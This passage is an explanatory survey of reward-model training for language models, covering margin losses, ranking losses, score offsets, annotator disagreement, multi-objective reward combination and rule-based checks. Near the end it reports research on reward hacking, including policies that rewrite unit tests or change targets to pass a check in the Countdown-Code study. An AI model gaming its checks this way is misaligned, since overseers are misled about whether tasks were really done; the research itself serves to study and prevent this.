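The basic loss ignores how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Touvron and colleagues had this information for every pair, so they subtracted a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(r_c − r_r − m).

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, adding a margin of 1 lowers the term in brackets from 0.8 to −0.2 and raises the loss from 0.37 to about 0.80. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, but its loss is higher than it would be for a tie without a margin. The gradient on each score rises in magnitude from 0.31 to 0.55, so training pushes the scores further apart.

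Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness model. From the strongest preference to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
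| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most where the responses clearly differed, but even there the gain was only 1.6 points. They also split the scores into a high cluster and a low cluster, and larger margins made the split sharper. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards.

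*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* keeps the rest of the loss but removes the margin, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". One likely reason is that, with enough data, the reward model can learn the size of a gap from how often people agree. If nearly everyone prefers one kind of answer to another, the ordinary loss already produces a large gap between them. Another likely reason is that the Llama Team discarded pairs with weak preferences, which left only two levels. Under Llama 2's small margins, these would have had margins of 1 and 2/3, which hardly distinguish them.

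Across all four strengths of preference, Llama 2's final helpfulness model was right on 63.2% of its own test set. GPT-4 scored 58.6% on the same set when the team simply asked it to choose the better answer. The overall figure is low mainly because many pairs were close, and close pairs became more common as Llama 2-Chat improved and annotators found it harder to choose between two good answers. A reward model with an overall accuracy in the low sixties can therefore still be fairly reliable about large differences, which Touvron and colleagues consider the most important for improving the chat model. Accuracy was still rising with model size and data when they stopped.

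### Rankings of three, packed rows and a single pass

A pairwise loss can also handle Llama 3's three-way rankings (edited, chosen, rejected), because each ranking contains three pairs. If the edited response scores 2.0, the chosen one 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the score gaps between pairs are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, and the average loss is about 0.31.

For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparison pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert explains that shuffling them into the dataset as if they were independent makes the reward model overfit. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than a prompt with four.

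Another solution is to use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives a probability to the whole ranking by treating it as a series of choices. The top response is picked from the full set, the next from those that remain, and so on. With the three scores above, the edited response comes first with a probability of 0.61, and the chosen response then beats the rejected one with a probability of 0.69, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.42. With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. The developers of Starling, an early open chat model, used Plackett–Luce. The Llama Team kept Llama 2's pairwise loss, so each of its three-way rankings presumably counts as three pairs.

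The Llama Team also changed how it feeds responses into the network. The standard method puts each response in its own row with the prompt and any earlier conversation, so the network processes the same conversation two or three times. The Llama Team instead put the conversation in a row once, followed by all the responses in random order. Llama 3's training examples average about 1,042 tokens, of which 758 are the conversation and 284 are the response. At those lengths, a shared row reduces the total from about 2,080 tokens to 1,330 for two responses, and from about 3,130 to 1,610 for three.

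The Llama Team describes this as an approximation. In a shared row, the network may process later responses with the earlier ones as context, but in rejection sampling it normally scores each response alone. The random order at least prevents the reward model from learning, for example, that the best response always comes first. In its tests, the team found that packing made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

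Developers generally train a reward model for a single epoch, or one pass over the data. Touvron and colleagues did so after finding in earlier experiments that longer training could lead to over-fitting, although they used two epochs for SFT. The loss helps to explain the difference, because it never quite reaches zero and so every further pass widens the gap between the scores of two responses the network has already seen, even if the annotator was unsure or wrong. A network with billions of weights can widen that gap by memorising the pairs, which doesn't help it score new ones.

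In each round, the Llama Team trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, not only the latest batches.

### Comparing scores across prompts

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Suppose two responses to a coding prompt score 1.2 and 0.4, and two responses to a chat prompt score 3.2 and 2.4. Both gaps are 0.8, so both losses are 0.37. Adding 5 to both coding scores changes neither loss. The new scores therefore fit the comparisons just as well, even though both coding responses now score above both chat responses instead of below them.

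Such a shift could come from the output layer's weights on entries of the hidden state that may depend only on the prompt, such as one that indicates whether the prompt is about code. An entry like this is the same for both responses, so it cancels out when the loss subtracts one score from the other, and training on comparisons gives no direct information about its weight. The weight can add any amount to the score of every coding response, depending on where it started and on side effects of training. For this reason, Liu, Shi and Sun recommend either fixing the zero point by convention or reading the scores only as rankings.

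The effect of adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-N is unaffected because it compares responses to a single prompt. The ideal policy under PPO's reward and KL penalty doesn't change either, because the penalised objective only trades off responses to the same prompt against each other. Applying one cut-off to every capability is riskier. For instance, if developers filter training data by absolute score, a shift could remove most of the coding examples and keep mediocre chat.

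A gap of 1 between two responses' rewards predicts that about 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response, whether the prompt is about code or chat. But the difference in quality may be larger in one case than in the other. Tired or unqualified annotators agree less often on which response is better, so gaps will be smaller in a capability with poor labels.

Some evidence suggests that scores are more comparable in practice than the theory guarantees. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to rate individual answers from 1 to 7, with three reviews for each, and compared the ratings with the reward scores. They found the two "well calibrated" overall and concluded that they could use a single response's score to measure its quality. The same network scores every prompt, so similar prompts probably get similar shifts. But this test averaged over helpfulness prompts and, separately,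 over safety prompts, so it doesn't show whether a coding answer and a chat answer of equal quality get the same score. A reward model covering several capabilities would need them to.

Developers can fix the scale more directly by adding labels for single responses. Llama 2's annotators had marked whether each response in the safety data was safe, and Touvron and colleagues added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. A negative score then marks a response as unsafe. The extra term raised the share of unsafe responses that scored below zero from 73.0% to 90.4%, but raised accuracy at ranking pairs of responses only from 63.7% to 64.5%. The extra labels thus taught the model mostly about the absolute level of its scores, which comparisons between responses don't determine.

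### One score for annotators who disagree

The loss described so far treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared opinion, but people often want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, their mood, or the guidelines they were following.

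Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college, trained on its users' feedback. Most of the users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no data on users' incomes, so it learns that information about the grant makes an answer worse. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but a minority no longer find out how they could afford college.

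Suppose 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves out the grant, and it is worth one point more to them. The other 20% prefer an answer that mentions the grant, which is worth 20 points more to them. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But the comparisons record only which answer each user preferred, and 80% of users preferred the one that leaves out the grant, so the best-fitting reward model scores that answer higher by about 1.4.

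Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for any number of responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another response, averaged over all the responses, with the comparison against itself counted as a half. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and a small penalty on large scores.

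Suppose annotators rank three answers to a coding question: only the code, the code with a short explanation, and the code with a long lecture. Sixty percent of them like brevity and rank the answers in that order. The other 40 percent want an explanation, so they rank the short explanation first, the lecture second and the bare code last.

| Answer | Preferred to bare code | Preferred to short explanation | Preferred to lecture | Borda count |
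|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare code | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Short explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| Lecture | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The short explanation gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the bare code to it. With the lecture's score set to 0, the bare code scores about 1.24 and the short explanation about 1.55, so the reward model predicts that only 42% of people prefer the bare code. Without the lecture, the bare code would have scored higher. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developers sampled.

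The result looks sensible here, since nobody dislikes the short explanation. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule gives annotators who understand it an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the lecture to the short explanation, the short explanation's Borda count would drop to 0.43 and the bare code would come first. Misreporting is probably a minor concern with paid annotators, who have little stake in the outcome, but a larger one when a company trains on feedback from its users.

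A reward model that covers several capabilities combines several sets of standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Once developers merge the two parts, nothing in the input shows which standard applied. Mixing capabilities should usually cause less trouble, because the prompt tends to show whether the task is coding or chat. Requests that mix the two are more likely to cause trouble. For example, a coding specialist and a general annotator may prefer different answers to a beginner's question about an error message.

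Information about the strength of preferences can help. If annotators rate each response and developers train the model to predict the ratings by least squares, the scores converge to the average value over all annotators. In the Pell Grant example, that would favour mentioning the grant. This assumes that people use the rating scale in the same way, but developers adopted comparisons because people use rating scales differently. The Llama Team's filter may have a similar effect. If the 80% had marked their preference as "slightly better", the team would have discarded their votes and kept those of the 20%.

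Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that annotators, or their guidelines, disagree. On Anthropic's data, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels showing which pairs came from the helpfulness part of the dataset and which from the harmlessness part. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, often by making a harmful answer look helpful, so that the answer scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. Penalising responses with uncertain scores made the reward model prefer the jailbroken answer much less often.

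## One score for everything, or several scores combined

Llama 3's general reward model gives each response one score, whether the prompt asks for code or conversation. Llama 2 had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so Meta also needed a rule for combining their scores. Any developer with several scores needs such a rule, because best-of-N and PPO both use a single number for each response. A developer with a single reward model also combines several standards, but does so earlier and less visibly, through the mix of training comparisons and the instructions to annotators.

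### Arguments for one model and for several

The main argument for a single reward model is that what it learns from one capability can help with another, as votes on mathematics answers helped with chat in the WorldPM experiments. A separate coding reward model for Llama 3 would have had less than 7% of the comparisons to learn from. A single model also takes less compute to run, since scoring every response with a second model of the same size would double the work.

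The main argument for several models is that objectives such as helpfulness and safety can conflict, and a model trained on both sets of labels has to infer which guidelines applied to each pair of responses. Separate scores also make errors easier to trace. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of a score that is 40% due to a response's helpfulness and 60% due to its length. Developers who see only the total may not notice the problem until the policy starts writing long answers, but if they can see both parts, they can remove the one for length.

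How serious the conflict is depends on what the scores measure. Capabilities such as coding and chat mostly apply to different prompts, so a developer with separate reward models could send each prompt to the right one, as long as the scores were on a common scale. Helpfulness and safety apply to the same response, so the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Most experiments on combining scores involve this kind of trade-off, and only some of their findings apply to capabilities.

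### Llama 2's two reward models

Touvron and colleagues trained separate models because earlier work had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off. Each model was the more accurate one on its own kind of comparison:

| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta's safety pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness pairs | 72.0% | 55.4% |
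| Anthropic's harmlessness pairs | 71.0% | 74.7% |

The helpfulness and safety reward models differ much more in accuracy on helpfulness pairs than on safety pairs. Where annotators had marked one response "significantly better", the helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs and the safety model on only 64.6%. For safety pairs, the figures were 89.9% for the helpfulness model and 94.3% for the safety model.

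The training data probably explains much of this. Only 10% of the safety model's data was helpfulness data, while the helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of data from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The helpfulness model was therefore already partly a mixed model, and it scored only 1.7 points below the safety model on Meta's safety pairs.

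Touvron and colleagues suggest that a single model would have a harder task because it would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better response. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't include a single model trained on all the data. Nor does the appendix section on the tension between helpfulness and safety, which adds scatter plots and two example responses. The results show that a model trained mostly on safety data is poor at judging helpfulness, but they don't show that one model can't judge both well.

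Anthropic had tried the single model a year earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A model trained on only one kind picked the wrong response well over half the time on the other. One would expect this if refusals tend to win harmlessness comparisons and lose helpfulness ones. When trained on both kinds, one model could learn both standards, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues think larger models may be better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones, which is the extra task that Touvron and colleagues worried about. If so, the case for separate models is weaker for larger reward models.

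### Llama 2's piecewise rule

Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models can give the same response very different scores, as two of Meta's examples show. The scores range from 0 to 1 after the logistic function is applied. A response explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

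For PPO, Touvron and colleagues used only one of the two scores for each response:

- If they had tagged the prompt as one that might elicit an unsafe response, the safety score counts.
- If the safety score is below 0.15, it counts whatever the prompt.
- Otherwise the helpfulness score counts.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. A threshold of 0.5 would catch about 90%. The team doesn't explain why it chose the lower value, but a false alarm replaces a good answer's helpfulness score with a very low one, and a policy trained with many false alarms would learn to be overcautious.

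The tags have to catch much of what the threshold misses. For example, the Ponzi response's safety score of 0.21 is above the threshold, so it gets 0.21 if the prompt is tagged and 0.98 if it isn't.

Next, the team applied the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), to the result. The logit reverses the logistic function, so 0.21 becomes about −1.3 and 0.98 becomes about 3.9. The team then whitened these values, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This rescaling made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

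The rule is easy to understand, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for a very low safety score. But the combined score jumps at the threshold, so a slightly less safe response can score higher. On an untagged prompt, for example, a useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05 if its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Such cases are probably rare, but any rule that switches between two scores will have some unless the scores are equal at the switching point.

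### One model with several outputs

Developers can get several scores from one model by giving it several outputs. NVIDIA trained reward models this way on the HelpSteer2 ratings, which cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final layer of the larger model, Nemotron-4 340B Reward, outputs a score for each of these five qualities (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024).

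The training also differs from Llama 3's, because the model learns to predict each rating, from 0 to 4, by minimising the squared error. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that this makes scores comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, because all the predictions use the same rating scale. The ratings also preserve how much better one response is than another. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that reducing ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" makes a pair rated 1 and 5 on a five-point scale the same training example as a pair rated 2 and 3.

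To get one number, developers take a weighted sum. For a 70-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3, Wang, Dong and colleagues used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

with no weight on complexity or verbosity. They picked these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts, so RewardBench is no longer an independent test of the combined score.

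NVIDIA found that models trained this way are better at separating helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. The reasoning is that a model with a separate output for verbosity doesn't need to treat length as a sign of quality. RewardBench gives some indirect support. The runner-up in NVIDIA's table, a model from Cohere, scored higher than Nemotron-4 340B Reward on chat, safety and reasoning, but scored only 71.3% to Nemotron's 87.1% on Chat Hard, the category where superficial features are most likely to mislead. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of having five outputs, because the two models also had different training data, and Wang, Dong and colleagues credit the Chat Hard result to HelpSteer2's focus on telling good responses from excellent ones.

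The five outputs are also partly redundant. In HelpSteer2, ratings for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943. Coherence has a correlation of 0.498 with helpfulness, and verbosity only 0.060. The weighted sum above is therefore close to a single quality score with a bonus for coherence.

Fixed weights have another drawback for a model that covers many kinds of request. Wang, Xiong and colleagues note that safety should count heavily on a prompt likely to draw out an unsafe response, but hardly matters for help with a mathematics problem. Their model, ArmoRM, sets the weights from the prompt. They built it in stages:

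1. They took an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model, a product of the Bradley–Terry loss, and froze it.
2. They fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings from its hidden state, using eight datasets. Because the network was frozen, they could save the hidden states once and run this step on an ordinary processor.
3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Without this step, most of the 19 scores favoured long responses, and no set of positive weights could have removed the bias.
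4. They trained a small gating network, which reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The training used preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss on the weighted sum.

ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the reward model it started from and 89.3% for NVIDIA's model, which is about 40 times larger. These scores include a half-weighted fifth category of older datasets. The gains over its starting point were largest in Chat Hard (from 65.1% to 76.8%) and reasoning (from 86.4% to 97.3%), while ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. Some of the improvement may come from extra data rather than the design, because ArmoRM was trained on many ratings and pairs in addition to its starting model's training data. The results table also has no version with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much the gating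 network adds.

A gating network suits a reward model that covers several capabilities because it can give correctness more weight on a coding prompt and tone more weight on a letter. Developers can also read the weights and check whether they make sense. However, the network sets the weights from the prompt alone, so if someone disguises a harmful request as a mathematics exercise, it may reduce the weight on safety when safety is needed. The weights also change from prompt to prompt, so scores may no longer be comparable between prompts, and that comparability was one of the advantages of predicting ratings.

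### Comparing the rules on one example

A weighted sum lets a very high score on one objective pay for a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a sum that mostly prevents this. They start by choosing a reference response for each prompt and each objective, and call a response good on an objective if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. They then add up the logarithms of these chances:

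u = log σ(r_1 − r_1,ref) + log σ(r_2 − r_2,ref).

Adding the logarithms of the two chances is equivalent to multiplying the chances. If the judgements on the two objectives are independent for a given response, the product is the chance that the response is good on both, so the sum behaves like a logical "and".

We can test the rules on their own numbers, with helpfulness and safety as the two objectives. Response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each objective. Response B has a 99% chance on helpfulness but only 45% on safety. If we set both reference scores to zero so that all the rules are comparable, response A's raw score is 2.20 on each objective, and response B's raw scores are 4.60 on helpfulness and −0.20 on safety.

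| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, half on each | 2.20 | 2.20 | Tie |
| Weighted sum, 60% on helpfulness | 2.20 | 2.68 | B |
| Llama 2's rule, tagged prompt (before rescaling) | 0.90 | 0.45 | A |
| Llama 2's rule, untagged prompt (before rescaling) | 0.90 | 0.99 | B |
| Sum of log-sigmoid scores | −0.21 | −0.81 | A |

The weighted sum scores the two responses equally, so a small change in the weights determines which ranks higher. Under Llama 2's rule, the ranking reverses depending on whether the prompt was tagged, because a safety score of 0.45 is well above the threshold. The log-sigmoid sum gives a higher score to the response that does reasonably well on both criteria. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy for this sum would raise A's probability relative to B's by a factor of about 1.8, whereas the plain sum of raw scores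 would leave their relative probability unchanged.

The transformation also limits how much the policy gains by improving an already good response. Raising B's chance on helpfulness from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3 to its raw score, which makes the response about ten times as probable under the ideal policy. Under the log-sigmoid sum, the same improvement raises the response's probability by about 1%. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish a 99% response from a 99.9% one, so they would rather not optimise the policy for that difference.

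Developers still have to choose the reference scores, which take over the role of the weights. If the reference for safety is low, most responses count as safe enough, so training concentrates on helpfulness. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the scores of responses sampled from the SFT model. For both together, they used the median for each objective in best-of-N, and a somewhat higher reference for helpfulness in PPO.

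They tested the method with two small reward models trained on Anthropic's data and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. A response won if it beat the median SFT response on both objectives, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums in both best-of-N and PPO. The best-of-N result is better evidence of the "and" effect, because the responses stay close to the SFT model's and there is little over-optimisation. In PPO, the gap was widest when the policy had moved far from the SFT model.

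Applying the log-sigmoid function to the raw scores, without subtracting a reference, gave worse results than leaving the scores untransformed. This happens because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary offset. If that offset puts every response to a coding prompt above 5, the function maps them all close to its maximum, and the policy gets almost no extra reward for improving them.

The independence assumption is harder to check. If an annotator bases both judgements on one overall impression of a response, the sum counts a single fault twice. The experiments also covered no more than two objectives. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

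A stricter version of "and" gives a reward only if a response meets every requirement. *LANG* (2026), a method for training multilingual reasoning, gives 1 to a response that is in the language of the question, follows the required format and has the correct answer, and 0 to any other response, so meeting one requirement can't make up for failing another. But a response that fails one requirement gets the same reward as one that fails all of them, which could leave a weak policy with little to learn from.

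### What happens to fixed weights during training

Even developers with a single learned reward model now often have several scores to combine, because they also use rules to check answers and formats. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several examples. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, combined checkable rewards, a learned reward model and a length reward, with an explicit weight on the length reward. A sum with fixed weights is still the usual method, according to *SPARD* (2026) and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026).

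Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

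GRPO's rescaling can erase differences between rewards that developers have already added together. Suppose each group has two responses, scored on two pass-or-fail checks. In one group, the better response passes one check and the other response passes none, so the totals are 1 and 0. In another group, the better response passes both checks and the other response passes none, so the totals are 2 and 0. After rescaling, the advantages are 1 and −1 in both groups, so passing both checks gets no higher advantage than passing one. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately before adding them. The response that passes both checks then gets an advantage of 2, and the response that passes one gets 1.

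Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a more damaging failure. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, on mathematics problems with GRPO. A response could earn up to one point each for a correct answer, the required format and keeping within a length budget. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score for format and length must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

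None of the three rewards was faulty. Training had favoured short, well-formatted wrong answers because they earn two points, while a correct answer that runs too long and never closes its formatting tags earns one. Such a policy also has trouble recovering, because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers when a group contains both correct and incorrect responses. Each group here had eight responses. If all problems were equally hard, about 9% of groups would contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, compared with 47% at 0.090.

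Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. Each reward gets a priority that is the product of three factors:

- **Shortfall** is large if the reward's recent average is below the average of all the rewards.
- **Volatility** is large if the reward varies a lot relative to its average.
- **Progress** is large if the reward has stopped rising or is falling.

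The method then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1. Suppose all three rewards are pass-or-fail and their averages are steady, at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for each of the other two. With the settings Yuan and colleagues used, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.73 and the others get about 0.14 each. The tidy wrong answer now scores about 0.27, and the long correct one scores about 2.73.

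They tested the trained models on three sets of competition mathematics problems, scoring all three criteria from 0 to 100:

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with GRPO | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed weights in the ratio 2:1:1 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
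| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics than before training. Adaptive weights made it better, although nearly all of the gain over the untrained model came from the two harder test sets. Compared with fixed equal weights, adaptive weights lowered the format score by about 24 points and the length score by about 25, and the mean of the three scores also fell. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that need long reasoning, which more often hits the token limit before the response is complete. Most people would prefer the model that gives more correct answers, but a developer who valued the three criteria equally would prefer the one trained with fixed weights. The advantage of adaptive weights therefore depends partly on the equal weights not matching what people wanted.

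Better fixed weights might close some of the gap. With the 2:1:1 ratio, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements still earns as much as a correct answer that fails both. Yuan and colleagues don't report results for a ratio in which correctness clearly outweighs the other two combined. With equal fixed weights, switching from GRPO to another algorithm also recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 52.54 under GDPO and 54.34 under PPO. Adaptive weights raised these figures to 57.24 and 57.79.

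There are other reasons to doubt the size of the improvement. The 60.72 is the best result among all the AMRP settings the researchers tried, and the worst, 54.45, is slightly below the untrained model. On a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, fixed weights raised accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87 rather than causing a collapse. Adaptive weights raised it to 18.60 with almost no loss on format or length.

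It is also hard to predict which reward a policy will neglect. On a tool-use task with equal weights, *SAW* (2026) reports the reverse of the mathematics case, with correctness soon levelling off while format kept changing. A developer who had put extra weight on correctness because of the mathematics case would have had little to gain. This is a good reason to track each score separately during training, even if the weights stay fixed.

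Adaptive weights helped much less when all the scores came from a learned reward model. Yuan and colleagues trained two policies on HelpSteer2 prompts using ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average score rose from 57.91 before training to 78.92 with fixed weights and 79.50 with adaptive ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 77.75, 81.01 and 81.55. Because ArmoRM also graded the final responses, the gain of about half a point from adaptive weights may not reflect a difference people would notice. The three scores are highly correlated and mostly improve together, so there is little imbalance for adaptive weights to correct.

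## Rule checks and written judgements beside the learned score

In the mathematics experiments just described, a program checked the answers instead of a reward model. Developers now use such checks widely for mathematics, code and instructions with exact requirements. For open-ended requests, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, some use a language model that writes out its judgement before giving a score. Coding, reasoning and tools supplied about 13% of Llama 3's comparisons, and rule checks could replace many of these. Most of the 82% in general English would still need some kind of judgement.

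### Checking answers with a program

A rule check, also called a verifiable reward, is a program that decides whether a response is correct. It might compare the final number with a known solution, run code against unit tests, or check that an answer meets a requirement to stay under 100 words.

Rule checks need no preference pairs, and a confident tone doesn't affect them. By contrast, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting. Rule checks also avoid the arbitrary offset of Bradley–Terry scores, because a pass means "correct" whatever the prompt.

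Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, give an early open example. After SFT and DPO, they trained their models with PPO on about 30,000 prompts of three kinds:

- **Grade-school mathematics** (7,473 prompts from a dataset called GSM8K). The program takes the last number in the response and compares it with the solution.
- **Competition mathematics** (7,500 prompts from a dataset called MATH). The program looks for the answer in several possible formats, then compares it.
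- **Exact instructions** (14,973 prompts). Each type of constraint has its own checking function.

The reward was 10 points for a correct response and zero for an incorrect one, with the usual KL penalty. The team did not include unit tests for code and left more complex checks to later work.

The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. The 70-billion-parameter model changed by less than a point on each. The 405-billion-parameter model improved from 59.9 to 67.3 on MATH.

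These gains were narrow, as the 8-billion-parameter model's average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8 and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell. The policy can therefore over-optimise even an accurate check, because correct mathematics answers are only part of what developers want.

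Tülu 3 still used a learned reward model, but as the starting point for PPO's value model rather than as a source of scores. The value model predicts partway through a response how much reward it will earn, so that the algorithm can tell whether the result was better than expected. Starting it from a general reward model worked better than starting it from the DPO checkpoint. Adding the reward model's scores to the rule check gave worse results than the check alone, but Tülu 3 tested this only on GSM8K, where the right number is nearly all that matters. A learned score might help more on tasks where people also care how clearly the answer is explained.

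An answer check also can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics (lists of written criteria), makes this point and concludes that rubrics complement rule checks instead of merely replacing them. In one experiment it covers, combining rule checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

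### A test that the policy can edit

A rule check is less reliable if the policy can change what the rule checks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task to measure this. The policy is given several numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7.

The policy receives two Python files, one with the problem and a blank for the answer, and one with the test. It can rewrite both, so it could change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or make the test return "True" whatever the answer. Either change earns the proxy reward, which depends only on whether the edited test passes. The researchers also checked each answer against the original problem, but never used that result in training. They counted a response as cheating if it passed the edited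 test but failed this second check.

Only two of eight open models learned to cheat when trained directly with GRPO. The next experiment added SFT before GRPO, using 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. These solutions were kept because they passed the test, which is a common way to filter training data, but about 1.2% of them had passed by cheating.

The models still hardly ever cheated after SFT, but several began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat without SFT, ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. With the same training, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed below 20%, so a model's size alone doesn't predict how often it will cheat.

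Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct apparently learned both a tendency to cheat and a particular trick from the examples. It rewrote the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating without any examples, changed the target instead.

Developers could close this loophole by running an untouched copy of the test on the original numbers. But coding agents often have legitimate reasons to edit tests, and Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of the same kind of tampering during the training of production models. The experiment also exposes a problem with rejection sampling, because developers who keep whatever passes a faulty check add the cheating examples to the SFT data.

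### Reward models that write out a judgement

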